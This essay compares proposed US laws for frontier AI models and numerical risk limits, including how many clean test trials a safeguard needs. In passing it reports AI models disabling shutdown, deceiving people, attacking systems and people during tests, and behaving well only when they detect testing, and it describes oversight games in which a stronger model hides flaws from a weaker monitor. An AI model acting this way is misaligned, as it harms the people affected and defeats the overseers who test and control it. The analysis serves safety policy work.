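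| | Romney bill (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Sanders–Casar bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more |
| Who examines the model | A new review office in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What a developer needs for release | An evaluation and a notice to the office, and no prohibition | Participation in the testing programme | Federal approval, once an initial pause ends |
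| Pass mark | "Sufficient safeguards", under a rubric the office would write | None | A ban on listed traits, with other rules left to the department |
| Penalties | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison |

Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have made developers evaluate their models with a test the office designed. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the results. It could have prohibited deployment if it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

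The bill left the office to decide what counted as sufficient. The office had a year to write its rubrics and send them to Congress, and it could have required stronger safeguards for more capable models, but it didn't have to. It also had to act to stop a release, because the bill allowed reviews without requiring them and prohibited the release only of models that the office had rejected. The bill didn't expressly make a developer wait for a review to finish, although the Secretary could have set timelines. With a budget authorisation of $50 million and many models to examine, the office might not have reviewed some models before they were released.

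The bill defined the baseline for measuring risk more carefully. The office would have estimated how easily someone could create a threat without any covered frontier model, then measured how much the new model added. A company therefore couldn't have excused its model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one, as OpenAI's clause about rivals might allow. But models trained with less computing power than the threshold could still count towards the baseline, so it would have risen as they improved. The office also couldn't have required tests for loss of control, because the bill covered only the five named kinds of risk.

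Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers loss of control and deception, and sets stronger requirements for the quality of testing. The Energy Department would have to use testers with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and methods at least as good as the jailbreaks it expected in real use. Developers would have to take part in this testing before deploying a model commercially, and hand over the model's weights, code and training data on request.

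But developers wouldn't have to pass the tests. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it had found, and the developer could release the model whatever the report contained. A model that helped testers plan a biological attack in nine out of ten attempts would be as legal to release as one that refused every time. The report would make it difficult for the developer to claim later that it hadn't known about the risks, and could become important evidence in a negligence case.

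The bill deliberately sets no pass mark, because Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to give Congress data for writing rules later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including standards and possibly licences. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". This covers both a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 and one that disables its own shutdown mechanism. Almost every model would score close to 100% on a measure that counted all such cases, so the department would have to separate the incidents by severity before the results could support any rule about risk.

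Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one in the other two bills and similar to the one in the EU's AI Act, which triggers extra duties rather than a halt.

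The department could meet the condition for ending the pause by hiring people and publishing rules, even if nobody had learned anything new about whether the paused systems were safe. Evidence would be considered after the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more firmly than either of the earlier bills, because a model would stay off the market until the department approved it. The department would write most of the rules for approval, with advice from a board of experts.

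*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would ban superintelligence regardless of any evidence that it was safe. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, unlike the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Only Congress could lift the ban, by changing the law.

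The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would leave more of the judgement to private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the government would license organisations to check whether large developers follow their own frameworks and whether those frameworks achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

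That second task goes beyond SB 53, because an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly and that the framework was still too weak. It is less clear how strict the auditors would be. Developers would choose among the licensed organisations, and auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. They could lose their licences for a serious lack of independence or for obsolete methods, but an auditor who was merely lenient might attract more clients. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the White House had been sceptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies.

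### A ban on traits that models already have

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This part of the bill does set a pass mark, because a system with any listed characteristic fails regardless of its safeguards.

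In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill's ban would outlaw AI that people already use. One listed trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen points out that when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they described existing models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. They also said these models can get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, including inside a company.

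The objection is strong, given the bill's wording. Nine days before Schlangen's article appeared, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for automated research, and under the Sanders–Casar bill much the same finding could lead to prosecution. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI, but a ban on any model that can deceive people would probably cover most capable chatbots.

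Some supporters might reply that the bill is meant to stop today's frontier models. In early September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented it as a way to hold companies to their promises to halt development when they couldn't operate safely, and complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The complaint was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, but supporters can fairly say that a company shouldn't be the only judge of when its promise applies. However, the promises covered capabilities that lacked adequate safeguards, whereas the bill would ban the capability itself.

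That difference removes much of the reason to gather evidence about safeguards. Even if a developer could show with 99.9% confidence that nobody could misuse its model's knowledge of biology, the model would still fail if it could help design a weapon. A regulator might reasonably choose such a rule if it thought that no existing safeguard could be trusted. The rule is harder to justify for traits that vary so much in degree. A model might save an AI researcher ten minutes a day or replace an entire research department, and the bill's use of "greatly" leaves unclear where between these the line falls.

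Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering recklessness makes the bill harsher, but it also discourages companies from avoiding tests. Any ban on capabilities that punished only people who knew their model had a forbidden trait would give companies a reason not to test for it. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a company that strongly suspected a trait and chose not to test for it could still be guilty. Thorough testing would reduce a company's legal risk, and not building the model would reduce it further.

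Casar has since suggested a narrower bill aimed at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republican support in the new Congress. Schlangen notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would therefore need a definition that separates ordinary programming help from a system that improves its successors with little human involvement. It could also require stricter evidence for such systems instead of banning them outright.

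### Who should have to produce evidence first

Opponents of these bills often argue that legislators should have good evidence of a danger before regulating it. In August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. They wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and that the bill neglected harms people could already observe, such as discrimination and misinformation. Rules based on guesses can protect against the wrong thing, and can burden researchers and smaller companies for benefits that may never appear.

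*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a reply by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand too much of it before acting. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. Familiar, easily measured harms also produce evidence sooner than those that are new or hard to measure. A legislature that waits for proof will therefore tend to act on the familiar problems, even if the unfamiliar ones are worse.

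Casper and his co-authors also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. These examples don't show that every demand for evidence is a delaying tactic. By the mid-1960s researchers had linked smoking to large numbers of deaths, whereas in 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty event that an AI system had caused. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who controls the research than as a reason to believe any particular prediction about AI.

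They mainly recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including having developers report on their risk assessments, giving outside researchers access and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act meet some of these goals, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do more. This approach answers much of the opponents' complaint, because a government can require disclosure without first proving that a disaster is likely. It doesn't by itself settle when a government should forbid a release.

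California's legislators faced the same "evidence dilemma" that the International AI Safety Report describes. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly warned that if capabilities improved in sudden leaps, waiting for more evidence could even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The expert report that Newsom commissioned took a compatible view. It favored basing policy on evidence, but counted careful forecasts and the experience of other industries as evidence, along with harms that had already happened.

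By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a test. These incidents made it much harder to call autonomous cyberattacks by AI hypothetical, although neither shows how likely an AI system is to cause mass deaths. Casar's argument doesn't depend on any incident. He told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Many industries do have to show that a product is safe before selling it, though they have better ways of showing it than AI developers do.

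The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Opponents usually ask what evidence a legislature needs before it makes a rule, while supporters usually ask what evidence a developer needs before it releases a model. Someone could consistently demand strong evidence for both, but the result would depend on which decision came first. If legislators had to prove danger before they could require tests, and only the tests could reveal the danger, companies could keep releasing models that nobody had shown to be safe or dangerous.

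The evidence a legislature needs should also depend on what the rule would cost. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. A disclosure law that costs companies $50 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least 1 in 2 million. A pause that costs the economy $500 billion a year would have to reduce it by at least 1 in 200. A legislator could therefore vote for SB 53 on fairly weak evidence and still ask for much more before supporting S. 5493. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, took roughly that position in September 2026, when its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

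## Proposals that set a numerical limit

The American bills mostly leave courts or agencies to interpret words such as "unreasonable" and "sufficient". A few researchers have tried to replace such words with a number, or at least to explain how to choose one. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, gives sample limits for eight kinds of AI risk. Koessler and colleagues explain how a regulator could choose a limit for AI but do not set one. In 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, calls this figure the "Compton constant". *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre (2023; current version March 2025), sorts AI systems into tiers of risk.

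| Proposal | Number or tier | Where it comes from | Confidence demanded | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, depending on the risk | Illustrations, with nuclear and electronics standards as precedents | None stated | Regulators, who set the limits and receive the developer's evidence |
| Koessler and colleagues | None for AI | Other industries' limits, or a weighing of harms against benefits | A safety margin that widens with the harm | Ideally regulators, otherwise companies |
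| Engels and colleagues | A probability to calculate, with no limit on it | Games in which one AI oversees another | None stated | Nobody named |
| Aguirre | Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence | The idea that danger grows as the three combine | A probability and a reason to believe it | An international agency, for raising a cap on computing power |

### Sample limits without units

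Wasil and colleagues give example risk limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, and widespread loss of control over AI. Their example limits are 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and for discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power.

The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are risks per model, per developer or per year, so a regulator would have to add a unit before applying them. If 1 in 100,000 is a yearly limit for each developer, 20 developers could all comply for 50 years and there could still be a 1% chance of widespread loss of control over that period. The precedents in the paper are more specific. For example, the expected frequency of core damage in each American nuclear reactor must be below once in 10,000 years.

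The sample limits also correspond only loosely to the size of the harm. Loss of control could mean human extinction, yet it has the same limit as a cyberattack that threatens national security. If the eight events don't overlap, a developer could meet every limit with a total risk of about 1 in 450. Nearly nine-tenths of that risk would come from the two categories with the loosest limits. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators handled a similar problem with rocket launches. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same.

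Wasil and colleagues want evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one test they suggest, the developer has to distinguish models that follow instructions sincerely from models that do so only when they think someone is watching. It has to do this using only the models' internal workings, in cases where their outputs are identical. The results would be valuable evidence, but it would be hard to use them to show that a risk is below a limit of 1 in 100,000, because even an impressive detection method could miss one deceptive model in 100.

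### Choosing a limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have three main ways to choose a limit. They can look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, weigh costs against benefits, or copy another industry's limit, as most seem to do. For an accident killing 1,000 people, the yearly limits set by different industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Maritime regulators worked more systematically, calculating how much benefit should justify a given risk of death and using aviation companies' revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI if much of its benefit came from basic scientific discoveries.

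Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit mainly to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and experts think ten groups a year would attempt one. The model could raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold would be the test score at which experts expect the model to provide that much help. If 50 groups tried, the same threshold would allow five times the intended risk. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions for now, not determine them, partly because estimates like the number of groups are so uncertain.

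### Calculating the chance of losing control

The Compton constant takes its name from a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal. In the story, the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues estimated a less than 3 in 100,000 chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which persuaded Compton to support the Trinity test in 1945. For AI, the constant is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system. Engels and colleagues note that experts don't agree even roughly on its value. Dario Amodei has put it at around 10–20%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it negligible.

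Engels and colleagues try to make the figure calculable by studying games in which a weaker AI guards against a stronger one. In one, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard looks for it. The researchers measured how performance changed with general ability, then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each model, once trusted, supervised a somewhat stronger one. Across a large gap in ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where guessing would succeed about half the time, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. The games are simple and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, so these results don't estimate the real risk. The researchers hope that more realistic tests will.

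They also show why a limit on one attempt isn't enough. If developers repeat the gamble at regular intervals τ, each time with a chance p of losing control permanently, the time until control is as likely to be lost as kept is:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

With one attempt a year and a 10% risk each time, the half-life is about 6.6 years. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, it is about 69,000 years. A regulator could lengthen the half-life by allowing fewer attempts or requiring a lower risk per attempt.

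Tegmark's request would make companies' beliefs easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from calculating a 15% chance of losing control, publishing it and continuing. In the Compton story, the people who made the estimate also backed the test. Companies that calculated their own figures would similarly be estimating the risk of projects they backed.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre proposes safety requirements that become stricter with a system's tier, along with a hard cap on the computing power that anyone may use. The tier depends on how autonomous, general and intelligent the system is. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, places OpenAI's GPT-3 in Tier 1 because it was very general but not very competent. It places the later o3 model in Tier 2 because o3 was also general and could reason at a human level.

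Like the measurable tiers in the European code, these let a regulator decide which requirements apply without first estimating a probability. But counting broad strengths can miss a specialised danger. A system that was brilliant only at designing pathogens might rank below a fairly harmless general assistant.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets a stricter standard for a guarantee, which must give a number for the probability of something happening "and a reason to believe that number". This separates risk from confidence in the estimate more clearly than most of the proposals do, although a regulator would still have to decide how good the reason must be. The international agency that could raise the computing cap would face the same question in judging whether this was safe, perhaps on the basis of provable guarantees.

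### How many trials a limit demands

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a safeguard fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The developer runs n independent trials that are representative of real use, and the safeguard never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

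(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 6,900 for 99.9% confidence. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 690,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |
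| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |

Under these ideal conditions, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trials, whereas making the limit a thousand times stricter takes a thousand times as many. A clause that specifies "high confidence" but no limit therefore omits the figure that has the larger effect on how much testing is needed.

The calculation also makes "commensurate with risk" precise. If the damage from a failure grows a thousandfold and the regulator wants to hold expected harm fixed, the permitted failure rate must fall a thousandfold, and the number of trials must rise from 3,000 to 3 million. The Dutch nuclear authority is more averse to large accidents, and its limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. A regulator that applied the same rule would need 3 billion trials.

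These figures are for a single use of the system, and widely used systems need much lower failure rates. Suppose people have a billion conversations a year with a chatbot, and the regulator allows a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000. If any one failure could cause the catastrophe, the failure rate per conversation must be below 1 in 100 trillion, which would take 300 trillion trials without a failure to show. The developer might argue that only one failure in a million would lead to catastrophe, because an attacker would still need materials, skill and luck. That would cut the requirement to 300 million trials. Most of the assurance would then come from an argument about attackers, which tests of the chatbot can't confirm.

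### Why clean trials are not enough

Even aviation can't show that it meets its limits by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about a billion hours of tests, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, the tests would still take more than a century. Their standard is also weaker than 95% confidence, since they calculate that a billion hours without a failure give only about even odds of another billion without one.

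Testers must also draw the trials at random from the situations the system will meet, reproduce its surroundings accurately, and judge every result correctly. Future use must then resemble the conditions tested. These requirements are difficult to meet for a frontier model. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they keep searching until they find one that works. Running 30 prompts 100 times each doesn't amount to 3,000 independent trials. If the developer updates the model, the failure-free record strictly speaking applies only to the old version.

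The calculation is no longer valid if a system can recognise tests, as AISI found recent models can. A model that misbehaved only when it had strong evidence that it was not being tested would pass 3 million trials as easily as 3,000.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes another problem that more trials can't solve. A system can pass millions of trials against a requirement that leaves out the danger that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to check a system properly against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, or to earlier mistakes about hazards and operating conditions. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

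For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining testing with a thorough understanding of the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of testing without failure let them expect about 10n more hours without failure. They can also build up evidence in stages. A new aircraft type might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few planes are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing could provide it. Each year without failure then adds to the evidence for the next year's flying.

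Both shortcuts depend on prior confidence in the design, which AI developers lack, so Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on simple guards that check the AI as it runs. If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and an independent guard misses one such error in a million, the combination fails once in a billion. Developers then need strong evidence for the guard rather than the AI, and this is easier to produce if engineers can analyse how the guard works. That analysis would be hard for a guard that had to judge whether a paragraph of biology was dangerous, because it would probably need to use AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking such guards with still simpler ones.

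They also recommend monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents that could be early signs of something worse. Companies collect evidence in a similar way when they release a model to a few users and then expand access. But this only works for failures that people notice and survive. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that a strategy of recovering from failure doesn't directly apply where the harm would be existential or irreversible, though it could help detect near misses earlier.

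### When the argument itself may be wrong

Trials can't show that a system meets the strictest limits, so a developer has to rely on an argument, which may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues' formula shows how much such a mistake could affect the total risk by adding the risk from a flawed argument to the risk estimated in the argument.

Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, comfortably below a limit of 1 in 100,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is:

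0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Lowering the developer's estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference. To meet the limit, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in the argument to about 0.1%, or show that the risk of catastrophe would be no more than about 1 in 1,000 even if the argument failed. It could try to show this by adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the argument, or by giving the system less power to do damage.

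A 1% chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where errors can be fatal, studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. A risk estimate can fail through its arithmetic, its model of the situation or the theory behind the model. If each had a 99.7% chance of being adequate, the estimate as a whole would have about a 99.1% chance. Theories of how AI models behave are much less settled than the physics behind many other risk estimates, so a reviewer could reasonably assume a larger chance of error.

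*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10^40. Even when the physics is good, the chance that such an estimate is wrong must be vastly greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that although a mistake could make the risk look too high as well as too low, almost any correction will raise an estimate that is already close to zero. They also point out that a second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of error comes from a shared assumption, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Barrett and colleagues' method is also vulnerable to shared assumptions.

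### False precision and hidden judgements

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to use them. Koessler and colleagues note that there are few past incidents, that researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. A company under pressure to meet a limit can exploit this uncertainty to produce the result it wants, with an "added veneer of plausibility". An estimate of 1 in 130,000 looks more scientific than an estimate of "low", even if both come from the same guess.

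Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a harm, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Small biases can still multiply. If five assessors each gave half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

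Setting a limit also requires people to agree on answers to awkward questions, such as how much to value future generations. Supporters reply that companies already answer these questions whenever they release a model, without stating their answers. A company that proceeds because the risk is "acceptable" has accepted some probability of harm, and leaving out the number only makes it harder for others to object. Price adds that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

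The objection is stronger against precise estimates than against precise limits. A regulator can require a yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 without believing that anyone can measure risk that precisely. If a developer's honest estimate ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the regulator could refuse approval because the evidence didn't rule out a risk above the limit. A limit that strict might block every frontier model for years. Legislators could then decide openly whether to accept more risk or wait for better evidence. Setting the limit before the tests would at least prevent a company from deciding afterwards that its own result was acceptable.
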